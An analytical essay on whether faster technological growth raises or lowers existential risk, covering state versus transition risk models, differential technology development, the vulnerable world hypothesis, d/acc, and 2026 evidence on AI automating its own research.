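In *Life and Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2016) compares a different kind of danger to Russian roulette. Nearly every new idea is beneficial, but each carries a tiny chance of killing a huge number of people. Jones finds that under many conventional assumptions about what people want, safety eventually matters more than growth. The best growth rate may be well below what is feasible, and in some cases it is zero.

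In the pure transition risk model, the danger comes from making each discovery. Making the discoveries sooner doesn't change the total danger, but never making them avoids it. Permanent stagnation is therefore the safest choice in this model, although it makes catastrophe certain under state risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a formula for when a society that faces Jones's kind of risk should stop advancing technology. If each doubling of technology carries about a 7% chance of catastrophe and γ is 1.5, society should stop once people consume 36 times the amount that makes life barely worth living. In the simulation, people today consume about 9 times that amount, so the stopping point would be about four times today's consumption. If the risk per doubling is 0.7%, the stopping point would be nearly 300 times today's consumption.

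Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If technology advances twice as fast, the annual hazard rate is multiplied by 2^ζ, but people take half as long to make the same discoveries. Without any change in policy, the total risk is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress reduces total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, and increases it if ζ is above 1. ζ could be above 1 if rushing makes experiments more dangerous, perhaps because researchers start the next one before they have learned from the last.

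A planner who sees the danger increase will cut consumption to pay for more safety. This moves the threshold from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1). If β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 1 + 2/0.5 = 5. The table shows what happens if society moves through a short stretch of technology twice as fast. The last two columns assume that people already give up some consumption for safety and that the value the planner places on the future doesn't change.

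| ζ | Total risk without policy | Total risk with policy | Extra cut in consumption during the sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.54 | 13% |
| 1 | × 1 | × 0.57 | 24% |
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.66 | 43% |
| 5 | × 16 | × 1 | 75% |

When ζ is 2, a sprint doubles total risk if nobody responds, but cuts it by a third if the planner responds as well as possible. That reduction would require people to give up 43% of their consumption while the sprint lasts. It is hard to think of a government that has imposed a comparable sacrifice in peacetime to prevent a kind of disaster that had never happened.

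In the simulation, the threshold also stays at 1 until around year 100, when the planner starts giving up consumption. Someone who accepts these settings therefore cannot use the figure of 5 to defend a speed-up today.

The result also assumes that a single safety effort can protect against several dangers at once. Suppose two risky experiments are due, and people can halve the risk from an experiment by halving their consumption while it runs. If the experiments run one after the other, people have to halve their consumption for two periods, but if they run together, one period is enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak from any number of laboratories. It is wrong for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. When most safety work is like protective equipment, the threshold should be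 closer to 1.

Real technologies usually involve both state risk and transition risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes the 2025 version of the paper on this case. If transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but the safest speed is above zero as long as any state risk exists. The post concludes that the way to escape risk is to move faster, not to wait.

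The safest speed can be above zero and still slower than today's, so that conclusion goes much too far. Suppose that, at today's speed, a stretch of technology carries 1 point of state risk and 4 points of transition risk, and that ζ is 2. Halving the speed doubles the state risk to 2 and halves the transition risk to 2, so the total falls from 5 to 4. Doubling the speed raises the total to 8.5. If the stretch instead carried 4 points of state risk and 1 of transition risk, doubling the speed would reduce the total from 5 to 4. The paper's theorem applies equally to both cases, so an assessor needs estimates of the two risks to know whether speeding up or slowing down would be safer.

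### What a skipped year is worth when it carries risk

Ord showed that an advance is a loss if it also brings humanity's end forward, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that an advance often improves the odds of survival. A short derivation, which appears in neither Ord's work nor theirs, shows that both can be right.

Let v be the value of the coming year and d the chance of an existential catastrophe during it. Let V be the expected value of everything after that year if civilisation survives it. Without an advance, the future is worth v + (1 − d)V.

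Now suppose that people skip the year. Under state risk, they avoid its danger as well, so the future is worth V:

Change under state risk = V − [v + (1 − d)V] = dV − v

If the risk comes with each step of development, people still have to take the steps that the year would have contained, and they still run the risk d. The future is worth (1 − d)V:

Change when risk comes with each step = (1 − d)V − [v + (1 − d)V] = −v

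The second result is Ord's formula for an end that moves forward. The first adds a gain, dV, because leaving a dangerous period early may save people who would otherwise have died. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the gain exceeds the loss if V is more than 1,000 times v.

If neither the hazard rate nor the quality of life ever changed, V would be exactly 1,000 times v, and an advance would be worth nothing. Skipping a year doesn't help if later years are just as dangerous and no better. Under state risk, an advance is valuable only if it leads to a time that is safer or better than the present.

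Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If humanity became safe from its own technology, it could expect to last at least 870,000 years. With a 65% chance of reaching that safety, V would be about 565,000 times v, even if life never got better than it is now. If all the danger were state risk, skipping a year at a hazard rate of 0.1% would be worth about 565 times the value of the year itself.

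Christiano put a much lower value on a year of progress because he left out man-made dangers, which he expected progress to make arrive sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count the ongoing danger from weapons that already exist. They estimate that the hazard rate is at least 870 times the natural rate, so most of the disagreement is about how to classify man-made risk.

For a mixture, let s be the share of d that is state risk, and let e be any extra risk that comes from going faster. The change in value is (sd − e)V − v. If d is 0.1% and half of it is state risk, a one-year advance removes 0.05 percentage points of risk. The advance improves the odds if going faster adds 0.03 points, but worsens them if it adds 0.08. When V is very large, the decision depends almost entirely on whether sd is greater than e.

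### Where the argument can fail

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth eliminates any chance of survival. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a second factor, which shrinks on a fixed schedule as safety policies and tools improve. If technology grows roughly as the square root of time, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as time to the power of 1.5 and the second factor shrinks on the same schedule as before, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

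This is a serious limitation because hardly any real proposal is a uniform advance. Even a subsidy for all of science would probably not make diplomats negotiate faster. A participant in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worried that risk might be low now but rise to a very high peak later, and suggested spending more on safety without changing the rate of growth. If safety work takes a fixed number of years however advanced technology is, reaching the peak sooner leaves less time to prepare.

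The model also assumes that governments respond well. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that they do not, even by the standards of people who discount the future conventionally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion well over ten years would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. A sensible planner would already be spending that money, because it would remove about a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption.

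Actual spending seems very low by comparison. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant total, because regulation also has costs and much ordinary disaster prevention reduces existential risk.

If governments responded to each level of technology equally badly at any speed, faster progress would still reduce the time spent at each dangerous level, so poor policy alone doesn't make faster progress dangerous. It can become dangerous when governments respond worse because they have less time. For example, a regulator who needs ten years to understand a new technology will do worse if the next one arrives after five.

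Rivalry between countries is a more basic problem, because it can keep people from buying safety however rich they get. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, fear of conquest can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption. A government may know that a weapon endangers everyone and still build it because its enemy might. More wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety.

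The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period with much safer times to follow. According to an online *Summary* of his work, he regards Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the Kuznets curve as the best argument that it is. But that version made risk depend on consumption, and Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from technology. People may be no safer if they consume less while dangerous knowledge keeps spreading.

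Part of this objection does not apply to the 2024 model, because better technology now raises the hazard rate directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the model robust to Thorstad's criticism. But they assume β is greater than α, which means a society can always reduce risk by keeping consumption constant and spending all additional income on safety. That is plausible for accidents in a few large laboratories, but much less so if technology lets any small group make a lethal pathogen at home. If β is not greater than α, a catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

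Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts can still find an advance worthwhile if most of today's danger is state risk. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that people will reach a safe period lasting 870,000 years. That chance alone makes V 8,700 times v, well above the break-even figure of 1,000. However, this argument relies on a small probability of a huge benefit, and someone who sets a low upper limit on the value of the future could reasonably reject it.

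The model also requires technology to keep growing for a very long time. Under the simulation's settings, the hazard rate takes roughly 1,800 years of 2% growth to fall below the upper estimate of natural risk. By then, technology would have multiplied possible consumption quadrillions of times, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's argument that growth must eventually slow almost to nothing. If growth stopped earlier, the hazard rate would stop falling too.

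This problem is less severe if safety comes from independent safeguards, all of which have to fail before a catastrophe happens, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose in one variant. The hazard rate then eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, and would take only about 700 years to fall as far from the same peak. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, so the exact chance of survival deserves little weight.

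### Telling state risk from transition risk

An assessor can identify state risk by asking which dangers would continue year after year if all research stopped tomorrow but people kept using the technology they already have. Nuclear war would still be possible, because the missiles, quarrels and faulty warning systems would remain, but the danger from the next virology experiment would disappear, because nobody would carry it out.

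If the same inventions arrived in half the time, the effect on total risk would depend on how the risk arises. If a danger builds up steadily while people wait for a remedy, halving the wait should roughly halve the total risk. If each invention carries a fixed risk, the total should stay the same. If hurried teams skip tests, hire untrained staff or have no time to learn from accidents, the total will probably rise. Accident records from industries that grew at different speeds might provide some evidence about this, although small accidents are an uncertain guide to existential ones.

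Whether a speed-up reduces state risk depends on what would end the danger. Faster research can bring forward a remedy such as a vaccine or a better detector. But if the remedy is a peace agreement that will take just as long to negotiate either way, faster research doesn't shorten the danger and may add new ones.

The same technology can create both transition risk and state risk. Developing a method for making viruses more lethal risks a laboratory accident, which is a transition risk. Once the method is public, someone could use it in any later year, which is a state risk. A general speed-up might bring good defences against that method sooner, but it would also bring forward the publication of the next such method. Speeding up only the defences would avoid this conflict, but that would change the direction of progress and needs a separate assessment.

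In conference slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply the distinction to artificial intelligence. They say someone who wants only to reduce cumulative risk should prefer faster AI development if three conditions hold: AI will soon speed up technology across the board, the danger is mainly state risk or does not rise much more than proportionally with the speed of development, and policymakers will balance consumption against safety well. Their example of transition risk is building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Someone who thinks this is the main danger, and that haste would make it much worse, should reject the second condition.

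*AI acceleration*, an article about the paper in the *Faster, please!* newsletter, ends by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful, saying that their result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. In their model, faster growth reduces risk partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. Someone who wants the growth without the regulation therefore cannot rely on that part of the result.

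## Which technologies come first

A vaccine helps most if it exists before the epidemic, so the order in which inventions arrive can matter as much as their pace. Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* because he doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that is sometimes violated may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, because a single violation could be fatal.

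He thought people had more control over how fast technologies develop, and possibly over their order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors developed before anything that could be used as a weapon. He treated developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible". That exception is hard to apply because nearly every government considers itself responsible.

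Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help build defences against dangerous nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts that delaying AI for centuries would probably be unwise, because other dangerous inventions would arrive in the meantime. But if AI is the most dangerous single invention, one extra year of safety research could still reduce the total risk.

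### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for research funders and regulators. It contrasts risk-increasing technologies with safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, explains the differences with examples in a separate chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*.

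A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology. For example, the United States began fitting electronic locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, which made unauthorised use harder. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the source of the danger, as a vaccine against a whole family of viruses would. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant.

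These technologies can fail for different reasons. A safety technology works only if the people who control the danger use it. Sandberg mentions a claim that the US military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. A vaccine, by contrast, doesn't need the cooperation of whoever releases the virus. A substitute works only for people who want the benefit and would rather avoid the harm, so it won't stop a terrorist who wants to cause harm.

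The abstract of the working paper *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Announcing the paper online, Sandbrink and colleagues also saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods and institutional design. On that definition, a better way to verify a treaty could count as a protective technology. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but makes the same modest claim that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing.

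### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) makes a dramatic case for caring about the order in which technologies arrive. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people don't know what is left in the urn, and they cannot uninvent a technology.

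Nuclear weapons need rare materials that only large, expensive facilities can refine, so few governments have managed to build them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. Millions of people would then have been able to destroy a city, and a few of them would have wanted to.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if it harmed them badly. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death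 of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Much of what he counts as devastation would therefore fall short of an existential catastrophe.

If the easy bomb came before any way to detect people building one, cities would soon start to be destroyed, but civilisation might survive if detection came first. Wen (2024), introducing the idea to engineers, quotes Bostrom's view that it matters whether a technology is developed, and also when, by whom and in what context.

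The hypothesis has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. First, Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Second, the protections he considers for the worst cases, close surveillance of everyone and strong global governance, could also enable a tyrant to rule permanently. An assessor would have to weigh that danger against the bombings these measures would prevent.

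### Closing a five-year gap

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and a complete defence against it in year 15. Each year in between carries a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe, and nothing else threatens humanity. The chance of survival is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The table shows how this chance changes with the arrival dates.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap in years | Chance of survival |
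|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 5 | 95.1% |
| Both two years earlier | 8 | 13 | 5 | 95.1% |
| All research twice as fast | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 97.5% |
| Only the defence two years earlier | 10 | 13 | 3 | 97.0% |
| Only the danger two years earlier | 8 | 15 | 7 | 93.2% |
| Only the danger two years later | 12 | 15 | 3 | 97.0% |

Moving a dangerous technology and the defence against it forward by the same amount doesn't help, because the gap between them stays the same. Doubling the speed of all research helps, but bringing only the defence forward by two years is nearly as good and would presumably cost far less. Delaying the dangerous technology works as well as bringing the defence forward by the same amount of time.

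Doubling the speed helps only if the defence speeds up too. If the defence still arrived in year 15 while the danger arrived in year 5, the gap would be ten years and the chance of survival would fall to 90.4%. This is a small version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case in which technology speeds up but safety work stays on its old schedule.

Sometimes, as with Bostrom's easy bomb, most of the benefit comes from having the defence before the danger arrives, rather than from shortening the gap between them. Suppose the danger also carries a 20% chance of catastrophe at the moment it arrives, unless the defence already exists. The chance of survival is then 76.1% with no change, 77.6% with the defence two years earlier, and 78.0% with research twice as fast. If the defence comes five years earlier, it is ready when the danger arrives, and survival is certain.

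In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that if advancing everything would be bad overall, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. Someone who defends progress by pointing to vaccines may therefore have an argument for advancing vaccines and against advancing much of the rest. Ord suggests that moral or institutional progress might be the parts to advance, and that it might even make sense to delay progress in technology, science and the economy.

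### Whether general growth favours the defenders

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* contains a simple model in which a general speed-up helps the defence. Large organisations, such as governments, can use the latest science, while small groups can use only what was new T years ago. Suppose large organisations defend and small ones attack. If science grows by a fraction g each year, then:

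defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

Here s and o measure how readily science produces safe and offensive capabilities, respectively. With a 20-year lag, 2% annual growth multiplies the defenders' position by 1.49, and 4% growth multiplies it by 2.19. Faster growth raises the ratio even if science produces far more weapons than protections.

AI could shrink this advantage by giving small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. If x is 0.5, the two multipliers fall to 1.20 and 1.37. If x is 1, the small groups catch up completely and faster science does not change the ratio.

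The model omits attacks by governments and assumes that the lag stays the same number of years however fast science moves. Its ratio can also be the wrong thing to measure, because one unstoppable weapon could kill everyone even if a hundred good defences made the ratio excellent.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite view of AI and suspected that slower economic growth would improve the odds of making it safe. Many teams and computers working in parallel can contribute to building a powerful AI, but he thought that making one safe depends more on a chain of insights, each building on the one before. Economic growth adds researchers and computers without adding time to develop those insights.

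For instance, suppose powerful AI is 30 years away and a theory of how to make it safe is 25 years away. Of those 25 years, 15 are for steps that must be done one after another, and extra staff could shorten the other 10. If growth doubles the resources for both projects, AI arrives in 15 years and the theory in 20, so AI arrives five years before the theory instead of five years after it.

Christiano replied that growth also speeds up most of what people deliberately work on, including education, better discussion and better government, while some harmful things continue at their old pace. He thought wars would not become more frequent as technology sped up, so fewer would happen before any given invention. People would also learn more over a lifetime, because they would not age any faster. A society like that should be more likely to notice a problem with an AI project and delay it.

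Yudkowsky wanted to know exactly how these general benefits would lead to safer AI. He also asked Christiano to consider whether the world would be better placed if it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, rather than whether a poorer world in 2013 would be wiser.

Part of the dispute was about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky took seriously a scenario in which one project's AI rapidly improves itself and overtakes everyone else. Christiano gave very fast versions of this a small probability. He also distrusted detailed scenarios, arguing that someone reasoning that way in 1800 would almost certainly have reached crazy conclusions. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's forecasts left out the astonishing stupidity found in history books. He said the debate had made him question his conclusion, but not yet reject it.

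His point about parallel work also applies outside AI. A trial that measures a drug's effects after ten years takes at least ten years, however many patients enrol. The point is less convincing where safety researchers learn mainly by experimenting on advanced systems, because they cannot start until those systems exist. Sandberg describes research on AI's motives as a field of theory and "increasingly practice", which suggests that it needs more than time to think.

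### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a version of differential development meant to keep the optimism of Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) described his essay, "My techno-optimism", as a response to the manifesto. He calls his approach d/acc, and CryptoSlate quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for "defense, decentralization, democracy and differential".

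Buterin favours technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a powerful authority. For large-scale physical defence, these include power and communications that keep working in a war. Against disease, they include cleaner indoor air, early detection and faster vaccines. He also wants secure software and cryptography to protect computers, and tools that help people judge disputed claims without a central censor.

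Buterin's emphasis on decentralisation distinguishes d/acc from the remedies in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". A world government that watches everyone might stop people from using a bomb that is easy to make, but nobody could stop that government if it abused its power. Air filters don't carry that risk, but they would do little against such a bomb, so d/acc suits dangers that many small protections can contain.

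Buterin points to smog, acid rain and the damaged ozone layer as problems that later technology helped solve. As in Andreessen's examples, people survived long enough to find the remedy. Buterin is also wary of weapons that look defensive, because military technology built to help Ukraine resist an invasion might be used in a completely different war a year later.

The movement has since broadened. The one-day summit at which Buterin, Hanson and Dourado spoke (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024) also covered brain technology, longevity and decentralised AI. It is hard to see how longevity research defends against any attack, though longer lives may be wonderful. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) summarises two proposals from a January 2025 update that go beyond building defences: making AI's users, deployers and developers legally liable, and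 equipping industrial hardware with a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. Somebody would have to control the pause, which fits awkwardly with decentralisation.

Another difficulty is that the people who pay for a protective technology don't receive all of its benefits. A restaurant that cleans its air also protects its guests' families and colleagues, who aren't its customers, so restaurants tend to buy less clean air than would be best for everyone. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) takes up this kind of problem, recasting AI alignment as the problem of aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, "including, crucially, the market", with differential technological development.

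### Dual use and foresight

Many protective technologies can also do harm. Researchers have proposed vaccines that spread from one wild animal to the next, which could stop a disease before it reaches people. But Sandberg notes that a spreading virus is itself a biosecurity risk, and suggests looking for ways to deliver the vaccine without one. Engineers could also give modified organisms a different genetic code so that they cannot exchange genes with natural organisms. The engineers would then have to make sure that the modified organisms did not gain an advantage over natural ones.

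People are often bad at predicting what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it for stealth aircraft. Cold War censors missed the military value of this work, so a research council could easily miss something similar.

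Sandberg thinks foresight is unreliable but possible in some conditions. Anyone who knew how much more energy nuclear reactions release than chemical ones could predict that nuclear bombs would be more destructive. Steady trends also help. People could tell from the falling cost of reading DNA that genomes would become hard to keep private. When a technology spreads slowly, people can watch what goes wrong and respond, as they did with cars.

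Mistakes about dangerous technologies also have different effects from mistakes about protective ones. Suppose 20 laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 88%, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But if 20 funders each independently have a 10% chance of recognising a valuable defence, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 88%. Sandberg therefore sees more promise in speeding up protective technologies than in holding back dangerous ones everywhere.

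### Whether the order of invention is fixed

Trying to influence which technologies come first would be pointless if they arrived in a fixed order. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy, came close to that view in a 2025 essay. It argued that the future of AI is already written and that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Inventors have often reached the same idea at about the same time, and civilisations with no contact developed many of the same tools and institutions. On this view, once the earlier steps are in place and a technology offers a large advantage, somebody will build it.

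Bostrom holds a related view, the technology completion conjecture, that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg accepts that this may be roughly true but points out that it does not determine the order in which technologies arrive. Optical telegraphs, which pass messages between towers by visible signals, were possible long before anyone built a large network. Vaccines could have come before long ocean voyages, and could then have prevented terrible epidemics in the Americas.

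The history of farming supports both sides, since several peoples invented it independently but thousands of years apart. Differential development requires much smaller changes in timing. In the five-year example, shifting the arrival of one technology by two years removes about two-fifths of the risk, even though both technologies still arrive.

Mechanize's argument is stronger against attempts to steer technology by persuading one developer to stop. If five laboratories are within months of the same result, stopping one of them delays it by a few months at most. The argument is weaker against large programmes that speed up neglected technologies. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goals forward by a decade or more, though he warns that both were arms races with a superpower's budget.

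### Solar power and encryption

Solar power is a peaceful example of steering that worked. Governments and researchers supported it as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they worried about running out and later because of pollution and climate change. It remained uncompetitive for decades, but the price per panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89%. Cheaper panels have made safer energy far more affordable, though climate change continues because the world still burns enormous amounts of coal, oil and gas.

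The US government tried and failed to hold back strong encryption in the 1990s. It restricted exports because it feared that criminals and hostile states would use encryption to hide their messages. But people could copy the mathematics and the code almost anywhere, and internet trade created a huge demand for secure payments. The government dropped most of the restrictions around 2000. It may also have misjudged whether encryption helps attackers or defenders more, since the same methods now protect bank accounts, hospitals and private messages. Buterin counts cryptography among the defensive technologies.

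Sandberg concludes from a longer list of cases that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties have to agree. Bans on human cloning seem to have held mainly because hardly anyone wanted to clone humans. The technologies that would most need a ban in Bostrom's vulnerable world are cheap and easy to hide, which is a good reason to work on defences against them early.

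### Checking a claim that a technology is protective

People who want funding or permission have a reason to call their technology protective, and people with something to lose have a reason to call a rival's technology dangerous. The dairy industry, for example, helped to keep margarine illegal in Canada for most of the period from 1886 to 1949. An assessor can test such claims with these questions:

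1. Which danger does it reduce, and by what steps? A filter that removes viruses from the air has a short causal chain. "It will make society wiser" has a long one, with many places to fail.
2. When will the danger and the defence each arrive without the proposal, and how far would it move each date? Money for a defence that a company would have built anyway doesn't shorten the gap.
3. Can research bring the defence forward? It is more likely to if engineers only have to improve something that already works, and less likely to if the delay comes from long trials or negotiations.
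4. What could a hostile user do with it? The assessor should ask people who attack such systems for a living, as well as the inventors.
5. Does the work also speed up the danger? A project to predict which viruses could cause a pandemic might help vaccine makers, but it could also give someone else a list of viruses to build.
6. Will the people who need it use it? A lock whose code is all zeros protects nobody.
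7. What result would show that it had failed? Supporters and sceptics should agree on a test beforehand, such as how many dangerous DNA orders a screening system catches.
8. How would attackers respond? If they could easily switch to a weapon that the defence doesn't cover, the assessor should count only the risk that remains blocked after they switch.

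## When machines drive the progress

The long rise in living standards happened while people did the inventing, worked the new machines, bought what the machines made, paid the taxes and served in the armies. Christiano's example of the cold house applies here too, because a past correlation is weak evidence about the future once the mechanism behind it changes. If machines take over the inventing, and later most other work, faster progress may no longer go with better lives.

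### How much of AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company rates tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

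Anthropic reported these figures about itself. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator chose the level. The share of work that Claude leads may also differ from its share of the progress, because those tasks could matter much more or much less than the rest.

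In *Research acceleration* (2026), another company's account of its own work, OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers because the tasks that are hardest to automate will delay the rest.

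Heavy use of AI in research does not prove that AI progress has started to feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose a test for that. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, even with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute (the computing power that goes into training). Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these links multiply to more than 1:

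return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

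Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimate, so the true gain per point may be lower. They also think the gain per point is rising, which would make the current gain higher than the average over the whole period. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of them add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

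Evidence from November makes that possibility more serious. After investigating Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks, METR found that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

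Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. If research as a whole had become twice as productive, the gain would pass the 15% test as long as the newer model scored less than about five points higher than the earlier one. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and their labour is only one input to research. Even a doubled pace wouldn't prove that the loop was self-sustaining, because Anthropic's computing power was growing too.

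Outsiders can check little of this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to verify. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

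### Better at making AI, and at what else?

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might do little for most people at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI, and at other work whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, while improving slowly at messier jobs like running a hospital.

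There are already signs of such a gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

Uneven progress can also stall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one process by a factor of 100, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5, nearly all of which goes to the process that AI could not improve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end unless AI starts to help with the slow part as well.

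The speed of AI research is a weak indicator of how fast life is improving. Broader capabilities may catch up with AI research, and people could then gain enormously from cheap medicine, teaching and energy. But machines that can do nearly all useful work would also weaken one of the main reasons firms and governments have had to treat people well.

### When nobody needs people's work

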